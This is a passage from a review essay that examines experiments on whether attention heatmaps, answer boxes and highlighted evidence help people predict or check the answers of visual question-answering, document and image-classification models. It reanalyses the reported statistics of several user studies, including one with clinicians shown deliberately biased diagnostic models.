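|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Accuracy, all cases | 57.18% | 56.87% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 64.02% | 63.16% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 49.31% | 49.56% |
| d′ (own arithmetic) | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| $c$ (own arithmetic) | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The last two rows follow from the accuracies. Without a heatmap, workers flagged 49.31% of the wrong answers and 35.98% of the right ones (100% minus 64.02%), so

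$$d' = z(0.4931) - z(0.3598) \approx -0.02 + 0.36 = 0.34$$

The heatmap barely changed the workers' bias or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). If the predictions were independent, the margin of error on the change in d′ would be about 0.13, and a true gain much above 0.1 would be very unlikely. For someone who flags 36% of right answers as wrong, a gain of 0.1 would mean catching about 53% of errors instead of 49%. The real margin is wider because five workers judged the same pairs, but a large benefit is still unlikely.

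This fits the measurements on the same model, whose heatmaps agreed with human attention about equally well for right and wrong answers. Two other groups saw error maps as well as attention maps, and they predicted the model's failures better.

### A gain when the model was wrong

Alipour and colleagues report a more favourable result, from 90 people who made over 10,000 predictions. Participants worked through as many questions as they could in an hour. The questions came from a pool of 3,969, which excluded yes-or-no questions and counting. Everyone, including the control group, learned after each prediction what the system had answered and whether it was right. There were six groups of 15 people:

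| Group | Explanation | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 4,124 |
| Spatial attention | A plain attention heatmap | 1,826 |
| Active attention | A heatmap that participants then redrew | 1,021 |
| Semantic | Boxes around objects, a diagram of how they relate, and text | 1,261 |
| Object attention | Highlighted outlines of whole objects | 1,435 |
| All explanations | All of the above | 846 |

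Overall, the explanation groups predicted the system's success more accurately than the control group. The difference was statistically significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061).

Only one of the five explanation groups saw a plain heatmap alone. The semantic group's boxes and descriptions came from Visual Genome, a dataset of hand-annotated images, and the model's attention determined only which ones to display. The object outlines came from a network with a different image encoder from the one used to produce the answers. Participants who saw these boxes, descriptions or outlines may have benefited from extra information about the picture rather than from seeing what the model used.

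The plain heatmap group shared in the improvement, and neither the active attention group nor the group with all explanations did better than it, which counts in favour of the heatmap. However, the reported p-values don't come from comparing the plain heatmap group on its own with the control group.

The p-values may also be too small. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assumes that every trial is independent. But some people are better at this task than others, so trials by the same person resemble each other. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

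$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials by the same person. Here $m$ averages 117. If $\rho$ were only 0.02 (an invented value), the divisor would be 3.3, and the 10,513 trials would be worth about 3,200 independent ones. In a simple comparison of explanations with no explanations, that would turn the overall p-value of 0.0001 into roughly 0.03. The result for wrong answers might survive such a correction, but the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests.

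The groups also worked at different speeds. People in the control group completed about 275 trials each, and people in the plain heatmap group about 122. If both groups used the full hour, the control group spent about 13 seconds per trial and the heatmap group about 30. Part of the extra time went into rating the explanations, but people who spend longer on an image may predict better for that reason alone. However, the control group got more practice, which should have helped them.

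A comparison within the explanation groups avoids some of these problems. These groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without, and Alipour and colleagues report better progress in the blocks with explanations. The same people did both, so differences in ability can't explain this. But the comparison combines all the kinds of explanation.

It is unclear whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just became more suspicious, because a p-value of 0.061 doesn't show that their accuracy on right answers stayed the same. The text doesn't give each group's accuracies as numbers, so we can't calculate d′ as we can for Ray and colleagues' data.

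### When an explanation seems helpful

Alipour and colleagues also asked participants to rate how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. When the system was right, higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. When it was wrong, higher ratings went with less accurate ones. (The chart's caption labels its two panels the other way round, but the text and the conclusion agree with each other.)

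Both results would follow if people assume the model is right when the heatmap covers the obvious part of the image, and also rate such heatmaps as more helpful. Their ratings would then reflect how much they trust the model on that question, even if the heatmap gave them no information about the model's errors.

Alipour and colleagues take the ratings as evidence that the explanations are effective, but they also note that highly rated explanations became more misleading when the system was wrong. The second observation matters more for catching errors, because a designer who chose the highest-rated heatmaps could end up with the ones that make errors hardest to notice.

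Participants also stated how much they had relied on the explanations. When the system was wrong, the people who did well had relied on them either very heavily or hardly at all. In interviews afterward, those who ignored the explanations said they had gone by what they remembered of the system's performance on similar questions. This is the kind of learning that feedback produced in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and it doesn't require a heatmap.

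### Redrawing the heatmap

Participants in the active attention group could change the heatmap and see how the model's answer changed. They first saw the model's attention map, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and learned the result. They then drew a new map over the image, trying to correct the answer if it had been wrong or change it if it had been right. The system multiplied the grid of image features by the new map, which strengthened features in the highlighted area and weakened the others, and the model answered the question again. Participants also predicted whether this second answer would be correct.

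In principle, this gives people information that an ordinary heatmap can't. For example, when the model called the dump truck a "pickup" even though its heatmap lay on the truck, a participant could draw a tight outline around the truck and ask again. If the answer was still "pickup", the model probably had trouble recognising the truck rather than finding it.

Participants predicted the model's second answers much better than its first, but by then they had seen the correct answer and the model's first attempt, which made the task easier. In their first predictions, they were more confident than the other explanation groups but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that one round of redrawing may be too little, and that participants could change only how the model used the image, while its answer also depended on how it processed the question. Still, an aid that raises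 people's confidence but not their accuracy could make them worse at catching errors.

### Heatmaps combined with text

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest gain on VQA. Its system answers a question, then produces a heatmap and a sentence to justify the answer. People saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had answered correctly. It had in exactly half the cases.

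| Explanation shown | VQA | Activity recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| From a text-only version of the system | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| From a version trained on ordinary image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| From the full system | 70.0% | 80.5% |

Activity recognition means naming what a person in a photograph is doing, such as mowing a lawn. The last two versions in the table both have a component that draws heatmaps.

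With the full system, participants' accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right on VQA rose 12.5 points, from 57.5% to 70%. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, 70% accuracy requires a sensitivity (d′) of at least about 1.05, and 57.5% requires at least 0.38. A change in how often people predicted success is unlikely to explain the whole gain by itself, because people without explanations would have had to predict success about 90% of the time, more often than even the untrained people in *It Takes Two to Tango* did.

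But it is hard to say how much the heatmap contributed, because no group saw a heatmap without text. On VQA, the full system scored 8.5 points higher than the text-only version. Park and colleagues show with several automatic measures that adding the heatmap component also improved the sentences, so better text may account for some of that difference. They don't report the number of participants or separate results for right and wrong answers. All eight percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 judgments per condition. If that guess is right, the 8.5-point difference could still be due to chance (p is about 0.07), while the gain over no explanation probably isn't.

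The explanation could also give away the hidden answer. The system feeds its own answer into the component that produces the heatmap and the text, and when that answer is wrong, the explanation tends to justify it. One of the paper's example questions is "Is this a healthy meal?" If a participant knows that the correct answer is "no" and reads a sentence about vegetables, they can infer that the system said "yes" and must be wrong. A heatmap on the vegetables would be a similar clue. Correct predictions made this way show that the explanations are consistent with the system's answers, but they are little evidence of whether the explanations help someone who can see the system's answer and doesn't know the correct one.

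### Learning what a model is good at

Heatmaps might help people learn which kinds of question a model handles badly, even if they don't expose individual errors. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two models. SVQA had the same basic design as the model in Alipour's first study, and SOBERT was a newer model based on the language model BERT. For each model, ten people saw attention maps and ten did not. Everyone completed 100 trials in blocks of four. Each block had one question about an action, one about an attribute (such as colour), one about an object and one about a count. In every trial, participants saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities. After each block, they ranked the four questions by how well the model seemed to have understood them.

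The score was the correlation between these rankings and the models' true order of accuracy. Both models were best at actions, followed by attributes, objects and counting. By the final blocks, the correlation for SVQA was 0.757 without heatmaps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For SOBERT, it was 0.611 without heatmaps and 0.921 with them (p = 0.000000037).

Much of the large difference for SOBERT comes from a low score in the group without heatmaps. The true order was the same for both models, so the two groups without heatmaps had the same ranking to learn. Their scores still differed by 0.146, about three times the effect of heatmaps on SVQA. With ten people per group, a few weak participants could produce such a gap. The tiny p-value also suggests that the test counted repeated rankings by the same people as independent observations.

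People who judge individual answers well can even be penalised by the score. SVQA answered 81% of action questions and 46% of counting questions correctly. If successes are independent, it will get the action question wrong and the counting question right in about 9% of blocks. A participant who notices this and ranks counting above action loses points, while one who always ranks action first and counting last keeps them. A higher correlation therefore shows better knowledge of the model's general strengths, but may accompany less attention to individual answers.

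SOBERT is very similar to the model that Ray and colleagues tested a year later. Both have four BERT-style layers with 12 attention heads, choose among 3,129 answers, and produce 7 × 7 heatmaps by averaging over heads. If both results are sound, such heatmaps can help people learn that a model counts badly without helping them predict whether it will answer a given question correctly.

### Why the results may differ

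The clearest disagreement about single answers is between Ray and colleagues, who found no benefit from a plain attention map, and Alipour and colleagues, whose first study found that explanations helped people predict errors. The simplest reason would be that most participants who saw explanations in Alipour's study saw something other than a plain heatmap. But this can't be the whole reason if the plain heatmap group's gain was real.

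Feedback could also matter. Participants in Alipour's study could compare each heatmap with the outcome for an hour and learn which features of the maps went with errors. Ray and colleagues mention an accuracy bonus but no feedback after each prediction. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave people both feedback and heatmaps and found no significant benefit, though they used only 50 practice images and few workers per condition.

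The heatmaps also differed. In Alipour's first model, a single attention map weighted the image features before they reached the part that chose the answer, so the map showed a step that the answer depended on. Ray and colleagues' map was an average over 12 heads in the last of four layers, which could blur differences between the maps for right and wrong answers. Alipour's maps were also finer, with 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. Alipour's study left out counting questions and yes-or-no questions such as "Is it raining?", so more of its questions may have had a clear relevant region, as "What is the man doing?" does.

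All the results so far are consistent with plain heatmaps helping a little when people practise with them on suitable questions. Ray and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from simply seeing the map.

### What changes when the answer is visible

Chandrasekaran and colleagues hid the model's answer because, with images and questions from the usual VQA dataset, people could trivially have checked whether a visible answer was right. The low accuracies in these experiments therefore don't mean that the models' errors were hard to spot. On questions this easy to check, a heatmap could help people predict whether the model will be right without helping them check an answer they can see.

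Seeing the model's answer could also make a heatmap more useful. The viewer can then check whether the heatmap fits the answer, as well as whether it covers a sensible place for the question. For example, if the model answers that a fire hydrant is yellow but the heatmap covers its red body, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the answer. Success prediction can't measure this benefit because viewers don't see the answer.

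Success prediction resembles some real decisions, such as whether to give a model a certain kind of question at all. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to people who can't judge an answer themselves, such as someone who doesn't know the species of a bird. Such a person can still know that the model tends to fail when the bird is partly hidden or the light is bad. But they would normally see the model's answer too, and a plausible answer might outweigh what they know about the model's weaknesses. The nutrition experiments by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a heatmap that doesn't help people predict success may still help them judge an answer they can see, and vice versa.

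## Experiments in which people see the model's answer

Checking a model's answer is closer to real use than predicting whether the model will succeed, but people can often tell from the image alone whether the answer they see is right. An experiment using only such easy questions would show no benefit from heatmaps, however good they were.

### When a heatmap can add to the image

A heatmap beside an answer can help viewers in two ways. They can use it to find the evidence in the image, then examine that evidence themselves. They can also use it as a clue about the model, and trust the answer more if the heatmap covers a sensible part of the image.

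These two uses can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026), the system was asked for the expenses for publications in 1987. It answered "10,646" and drew a box around the right entry, which reads 10,596. Someone who reads the number in the box will catch the error, but someone who takes the box as a clue about the system will trust the wrong answer because the box is in the right place.

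In current VLMs, Zhang and colleagues found similarly strong attention on the correct text whether the answer was right or wrong. Such heatmaps are poor clues to whether the model is right, but they could still show people where to look. A heatmap's sharpness doesn't seem to be a better clue. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the sharpness of attention maps is statistically uninformative about correctness, and advises against using attention as a trust signal for users.

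A pointer is most useful when the evidence is hard to find but easy to judge once found, like a house number in a large street photograph or one figure in a long form. It is less useful in the truck example, where the truck is easy to find. *DRISHTIKON* (2025), which presents a system for marking the source of an answer in documents such as government circulars, describes tracing the source by hand as laborious and prone to error. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a faint shadow on an X-ray, but a layperson who looks at the shadow still can't tell whether it is pneumonia. People who can't see the image need another kind of help, such as the text explanations with quality scores that He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested in *Believing without Seeing*.

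Pointers can also send people to the wrong place. *VisProve* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about scientific papers and marks its evidence, and includes two such cases. In one, the system answered correctly but put its box on the text next to the relevant chart, so a reader who looked only there would have found no support for the answer. In the other, the question required both an introductory passage and a later figure, but the system cited only the page with the passage and misidentified two types of ion. A reader who checked only that page would have missed the figure.

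### Guessing a hidden image

Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, tested explanations in a game called ExAG, a version of Twenty Questions with pictures. The player sees the model's answers but doesn't know which image they describe, so simply looking can't settle whether an answer is right. This gives explanations more room to help than in most answer checking. In the main experiment, a game went as follows:

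1. The program picked a secret image from a pool of 1,500 and displayed it among four similar ones. The player started with 10 points.
2. The player typed a question, which cost one point.
3. The VQA model answered the question for the secret image, choosing from 3,000 possible answers. In games with explanations, the player also saw an explanation for each of the five images.
4. The player rated how helpful the explanations were, then asked another question or guessed. A correct guess earned the remaining points, and a wrong one earned nothing.

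The two kinds of explanation were a pair of attention heatmaps, one over areas of the image and one over detected objects, and the model's answers to five related questions. Because explanations appeared for all five images, they could reveal how the model might misread each one. In a round with pictures of bathrooms, the fourth image seemed the obvious choice because it had the most prominent toilet. The explanations suggested that the model also detected a toilet in the fifth image, probably because it mistook a bathtub or sink for one. The player asked whether there was a sink and then correctly chose the fifth image.

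The 69 crowdworkers played 1,469 games. Each worker who saw explanations saw only one type and alternated between five-game sessions without it and with it. A separate group never saw explanations. Random guessing would win 20% of games.

| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won without it, same group | Difference (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heatmaps | 66.67% | 64.92% | 1.75 points |
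| Related questions | 71.48% | 64.54% | 6.94 points |
| Both | 69.03% | 63.25% | 5.78 points |

The improvement was statistically significant for all explanations combined (p = 0.0015) but not for heatmaps alone (p = 0.1). Ray, Yao and colleagues report a larger improvement for heatmaps, 5.52 points, but their baseline is the first sessions of all workers, including those who never saw explanations. The workers who saw heatmaps did slightly better than average even without them.

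The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If the four groups played equally often, each percentage in the table comes from about 180 games, and the margin of error on each difference is about 10 points. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that related questions work better than heatmaps, though they may well, because text is easier to interpret than a colour overlay.

In another set of games, about 60 people in six teams chose among 20 images and could use two extra points per question to get explanations. They won 47% of the games in which they got at least one explanation and 28% of those in which they got none. This is weak evidence for heatmaps, partly because players chose when to get explanations. The explanations also included objects that the model had recognised in the secret image and its answers to five more questions about it. This information would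 help players identify the image even if it didn't help them notice the model's errors.

The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter. Workers won more often when they rated the explanations as helping a lot, although the gain was slight for heatmaps alone. They gave these ratings before learning the result, so winning can't have influenced the ratings. But a clear and correct answer makes a game easier to win and probably also makes the explanation look more helpful.

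Other workers, who saw the secret image, the question and the answer, rated whether the explanations were correct. Players did worse with incorrect explanations than with none, and correct ones were not enough to improve their results. Incorrect explanations may have made players disbelieve right answers, as Ray, Yao and colleagues suggest, but such explanations also tended to accompany wrong answers, which make the game harder by themselves. For heatmaps, the correlation between the correctness of the explanation and that of the answer was 0.33. This is stronger than in later measurements by the same first author, which found almost no such link. However, the raters in this study saw the answers and may have marked a heatmap down because the answer was wrong.

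The result most relevant to error detection comes from games in which most answers were wrong. Without explanations, players rarely had a way to tell, and they won far fewer of these games. They did significantly better in games with at least one explanation rated above "indifferent" (p = 0.013). Ray, Yao and colleagues conclude that explanations helped players recognise doubtful answers and ask follow-up questions. But the longer a game lasts, the more likely it is to contain a good explanation, and the more the player learns about the secret image anyway. Comparing all games with explanations to all games without them would avoid this problem. The result also combines heatmaps with related questions, so it can't show that heatmaps expose errors.

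### Answers read from a box

Developers usually compute a heatmap separately from the answer, so the heatmap may not show what the answer was based on. Indrehus and colleagues built CoExVQA, a document question-answering system in which the answer depends on the explanation.

CoExVQA divides an image of the page into 512 patches and gives each patch a score between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the question. These scores form the question heatmap. During training, the system learned to match relevance scores from a model built for document search. The heatmap then adjusts the features $E_i$ of each patch $i$:

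$$\tilde{E}_i = E_i \odot (1+\gamma_i) + \beta_i$$

Two small networks compute $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ from the patch's heatmap score, and $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. Another component uses the adjusted features to predict a rectangle, the answer box. The system crops the page to this box, enlarges the crop, and answers the question using only the enlarged crop.

No text outside the box can therefore have influenced the final reading, but the answer may not have come from the text inside it either. For the question "What is the total bill amount?", the system once drew a box containing no readable text and answered "$1,000.00", when the correct amount was 262.05. It presumably produced that answer from the wording of the question alone. The heatmap constrains the answer less than the box does. When the experimenters erased the part of the heatmap that overlapped with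 the search model's scores, accuracy fell only from 33.5% to 28.1%.

To measure how well the boxes find the evidence, Indrehus and colleagues use coverage, the share of the true answer region that lies inside the predicted box:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of true region}}$$

Average coverage was 0.70 for correct answers, including those with small spelling differences, and 0.13 for incorrect ones. If every box either covered the whole region or missed it entirely, 30% of correct answers and 87% of incorrect ones would have an off-target box. A viewer who recognised every off-target box and flagged only those answers would have a d′ of about 1.65, far better than any result measured with attention maps.

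The design produces most of this difference. A system that can read only what is in the box usually fails when the box is in the wrong place, so a misplaced box is a sign of a wrong answer. This restriction also makes the system less accurate. On DocVQA, a standard set of questions about documents, CoExVQA scored 0.43 and the unrestricted model Pix2Struct scored 0.77 on a measure of how closely answers match the expected text, where 1 is a perfect match. When the experimenters supplied the true boxes during training and testing, the cropping approach reached 0.87, so the main difficulty is finding the right place. VLMs, by contrast, often seem to find small text but misread it, and a box would be a much weaker clue to those errors.

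The user study had 17 unpaid volunteers, 11 of them students. In the first part, each volunteer saw six examples, which showed the page, the question, the system's answer, the heatmap and the box. Four answers were right and two were wrong, but participants didn't know how many of each to expect. They said whether the explanation was enough to justify the answer and whether they believed the answer was correct.

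| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants believed the answer was correct | 88% | 9% |
| Participants found the explanation sufficient | 90% | 29% |
| Average rating of the box (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 2.88 |
| Average rating of the heatmap (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 2.26 |

Participants identified 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 with almost no response bias. This is excellent discrimination, but no group judged the answers without explanations. Participants could have checked the answers by reading the pages, so people shown only the page and the answer might have done just as well.

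There is some evidence that participants relied on reading. They found the explanation sufficient for 29% of the wrong answers but believed only 9% of the wrong answers. So in at least a fifth of their judgments of wrong answers, they rejected the answer although they were satisfied with the explanation. They may have read the correct answer inside the box, as with the publication expenses, or elsewhere on the page.

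With only two wrong answers, the 91% could also be due to both errors being easy to spot. A box around an empty part of the page would make the error obvious, while a box around the wrong company's name might not.

In the second part, participants saw six other examples without the system's answer and answered the questions themselves using only the explanations. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. Their average confidence was 6.4 out of 7 when the system had been right and 3.35 when it had been wrong, so people often noticed when the box failed to show the answer. But this part tested whether the box contained enough information to answer the question, not whether people could catch a wrong answer on the screen.

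If the explanations did help, the box probably contributed more than the heatmap. In the final questionnaire, participants gave an average rating of 6 out of 7 to the statement that the box helped them verify whether the answer was supported. They gave 3.71 to the statement that the heatmap matched where they would look, and 5.29 to the statement that heatmaps sometimes looked plausible but highlighted irrelevant regions. Participants always saw the box and the heatmap together, so the study can't measure the effect of the heatmap alone.

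Whether easier checking is worth the lost accuracy depends on the use. On PFL-DocVQA, a larger set of document questions, CoExVQA answered 61% exactly right and Pix2Struct answered 80%. If people could judge CoExVQA's answers there as well as they did in the study, then out of 100 answers they would accept about 54 right ones and 3 or 4 wrong ones, and reject the other 43. Someone who accepted everything from Pix2Struct would get 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Checking CoExVQA's answers may suit a legal or medical office that can look up the rejected cases by hand.

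### Highlighted evidence on web pages

Few experiments have let people check the answers of current VLMs. Research on trust in these models rarely involves users directly, according to *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025). No experiment seems to have shown people a current VLM's answers with and without a heatmap. The closest study, *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), used highlighted evidence instead of heatmaps.

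PageGuide is a browser extension that uses the model Gemini 3 Flash. The model cites the parts of a web page that support its answer, and clicking a citation scrolls to the highlighted passage. For maps, charts and other pictures, it draws boxes or arrows on a screenshot. In the study, 92 students each judged whether eight results were correct, four with highlights and citations and four without. Right and wrong results were balanced. Half the tasks depended on text and half at least partly on visual evidence, and participants had up to three minutes for each.

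| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right results judged correctly | 71% | 86% |
| Wrong results judged correctly | 60% | 70% |
| d′ (own arithmetic) | 0.81 | 1.60 |
| $c$ (own arithmetic) | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Participants got better at judging both right and wrong results, which greater suspicion or greater trust alone can't explain. Their sensitivity (d′) roughly doubled, and the small rise in $c$ means they became slightly more inclined to accept results. Accuracy rose from 63% to 74% on tasks with visual evidence and from 67% to 81% on tasks with text. The overall benefit was also significant (p < 0.01) in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same people and on the same tasks.

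Other aids have produced gains that seem to come more from increased trust. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several types of input, without heatmaps. Breaking the advice down by input type and adding explanations in words raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the differences between conditions were almost exactly what would be expected if participants had simply agreed with the AI more often. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so agreeing more was enough to improve the score. In *HoT* (2025), highlights that linked a language model's reasoning to facts in a written question helped people decide nearly 25% faster, but also tended to make them believe the answer was accurate.

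The PageGuide result has its own weakness, in one of its two kinds of task. In these "Guide" tasks, participants judged whether the model had completed a series of steps across several pages, such as finding a product and adding it to a shopping cart. Without PageGuide's evidence, some of them couldn't see what they needed to check. One participant assumed that the third item in a cart was an orange without being able to see it. The rise from 76% to 88% on these tasks may therefore come from having any evidence at all.

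The "Find" tasks are a fairer test of highlighting, because participants could search the same web page in both conditions. The pages had a median of about 10,000 words and 26 images. Accuracy was 53% without highlights, barely better than guessing, and 62% with them. Each figure comes from about 184 judgments, so the nine-point gain is close to the margin of error. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong answers on these tasks, so it remains uncertain how much highlights help people detect errors, even on long pages, where they should help most.

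Participants also scrolled less with highlights in the Find tasks (4.6 times against 6.0) and selected text less often (1.2 times against 4.2), perhaps because the highlights saved them some searching. Across both kinds of task, they checked right results faster with highlights (71 seconds against 82), but not wrong ones (77 against 76). People can stop looking once a highlighted passage confirms the answer, but if it doesn't, they may still need to search the rest of the page, because the model could have given a right answer and cited the wrong passage.

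These highlights mark an exact phrase or object, so they probably point more precisely than a heatmap would. They also have the advantage that they don't need to be faithful to help with checking. A person can read the highlighted passage and compare it with the answer, whatever the model used to reach that answer.

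## Experiments with heatmaps that highlight the wrong region

A heatmap that highlights the wrong region can warn people about a wrong answer only if they notice that the region is wrong and then doubt the answer. Suppose a model misidentifies a dump truck as a "pickup" and its heatmap highlights a tree beside the road. A viewer may not notice that the heatmap misses the truck. She may notice but still trust the answer, because she assumes that heatmaps are always a bit rough or that the tree holds a clue she can't see. Or she may not know which region should be highlighted, which is unlikely with a truck but common with an X-ray.

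These failures need different remedies. Clearer graphics might help someone who doesn't notice that the heatmap highlights the wrong region, but they won't help someone who doesn't know what pneumonia looks like. But most experiments record only the final judgment, and any of these failures can lead to the same wrong judgment.

### Where the map lies and what people expect

The evidence that viewers take a heatmap highlighting the right region as a sign that the answer is right comes from crowdworkers who predicted whether the VQA model built by Ray and colleagues would answer correctly. For subsets of the image-question pairs these workers judged, the experimenters compared the average relevance of the attention maps (their rank correlation with human attention) with the percentage of cases in which workers expected a correct answer. Workers expected correct answers more often in subsets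 with more relevant maps.

The workers never saw the records of human attention, so they probably compared the maps with their own idea of where to look. But the experimenters didn't move any heatmaps, so something else could explain the link. A picture with one large object in the middle may produce a more relevant heatmap and also look easier, in which case workers would expect success even without a map. Ray and colleagues don't report whether the group without heatmaps showed the same pattern. Each point in their plot is also an average over many pairs, so the plot doesn't show how strongly a heatmap affects a single judgment.

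According to the theory in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), viewers interpret a heatmap by comparing it with the ones they would expect. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two labels an image classifier had chosen, and some of them saw a heatmap. In a separate experiment, people outlined the regions they thought important for a given label, and the average of these outlines served as the heatmap a viewer would expect for that label.

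This account explains why the rule of thumb fails when the answer is wrong but the heatmap highlights the right region. The expected heatmaps for "pickup" and "dump truck" are almost the same, so a heatmap that highlights the truck fits both answers.

The rule fails when the answer is right but the heatmap highlights a relevant region that the viewer didn't expect. For example, a model asked "Is it raining?" might rely on wet pavement, while the viewer expects the heatmap to highlight the sky. She would then doubt a well-founded answer.

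Workers' overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without the heatmaps, so if the heatmaps changed workers' predictions on particular questions, they must have made about as many predictions worse as better.

### Displaced heatmaps on blurred photographs

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied what happens when the heatmap changes, using image classification rather than VQA. They imagined a smart camera that blurs photographs for privacy, labels them, and explains each label with a Grad-CAM heatmap. Blurring often moved the heatmaps of an ordinary network. In one example, the label was "fish", but the heatmap highlighted a man.

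The experimenters compared three heatmaps for each photograph. An ordinary network produced the sharp-image map from the original photograph and the displaced map from a blurred version. The corrected map came from a second network, trained to label blurred photographs while producing heatmaps like those for the sharp ones. Participants saw these maps with no blur, weak blur or strong blur.

The first experiment tested whether people could tell that a map was misplaced. Each of 32 crowdworkers viewed ten photographs. For each one, they first saw the sharp version with its label and marked the most important parts on a 5 × 5 grid. They then saw it at its assigned level of blur, with all three heatmaps side by side, and rated how well each map represented the label. On blurred photographs, the sharp-image maps averaged 7.83 out of 10, the corrected maps between 6.00 and 7.21, and the displaced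 maps between 3.05 and 4.98. The displaced maps also matched the cells that workers had marked much less closely.

The workers did notice misplaced heatmaps, but the experiment made this easy. They knew what the photograph showed, had just marked the relevant parts, and could see a better map next to the bad one. They also had no reason to doubt the label, so the experiment couldn't test whether a bad map would make them doubt it.

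The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Its 155 participants each viewed seven photographs, with one heatmap per photograph, for a total of 1,085 trials. For each photograph, they spread probabilities over ten possible labels and rated the heatmap, then saw the sharp photograph and rated the heatmap again. The table gives the first ratings.

| | Displaced map | Corrected map |
|---|---|---|
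| Weak blur: wrong label chosen | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Weak blur: probability given to the true label | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Weak blur: truthfulness rating (out of 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Weak blur: helpfulness rating (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Strong blur: truthfulness rating (out of 10) | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Strong blur: helpfulness rating (−3 to 3) | −0.49 | 0.60 |

Whichever map they saw, participants chose the true label 99% of the time without blur and about 80% of the time with strong blur. They still rated the displaced maps lower, so noticing that a map looked wrong didn't improve their labels.

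The halving of errors under weak blur is a borderline result. Each combination of blur and map had about 120 trials, and by simple arithmetic the difference of 8.7 points is about 1.9 times its standard error. There was also no condition without a heatmap, so the corrected maps may have helped, the displaced maps may have done harm, or both. The results count how often people chose the true label, not how often they accepted a wrong label or rejected a right one, so we can't calculate d′.

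Participants' comments show how viewers can misjudge a map. One thought that a displaced heatmap on a picture of a garbage truck "helps make a blurry picture more clear", then saw the sharp photograph and wrote, "it's in the wrong spot." Another complained that a sharp-image map had focused on the wrong thing, but changed his mind when the picture turned out to show a dog. A third said of a map for "fish", "that is not an area where I would expect to find a fish", and found the map helpful for that reason. That map was good, but someone who reasons this way could accept a misplaced map just as easily.

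### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Blurring affects both the heatmap and the viewer's ability to check it. A 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan avoided this problem by building models with a known fault and showing them to people who could read the images. The task was again classification rather than VQA, since the models rated the likelihood of three diagnoses instead of answering questions about the image.

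The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a real patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the main measure was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments.

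Two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six more had predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with heatmaps (226) or without them (231).

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps for a patient who didn't have pneumonia. The heatmap highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed the patient with pneumonia.

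| | Change from the 73.0% baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. They didn't recover all of it, since accuracy with heatmaps was still well below the baseline.

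Clinicians also showed little sign of treating the misplaced highlights as a warning. If they had, heatmaps should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard ones. The benefit was 2.3 points with the biased models and 1.5 with the standard ones, a difference far too small to be meaningful given the width of the intervals.

These percentages combine all three diagnoses, so they don't separate errors that clinicians accepted from right predictions that they rejected.

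The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has called for AI models to be transparent enough for clinicians to review the models' reasoning. The clinicians in this study had an explanation that exposed the fault quite directly, but it didn't help them enough.

### Good and poor heatmaps with right and wrong advice

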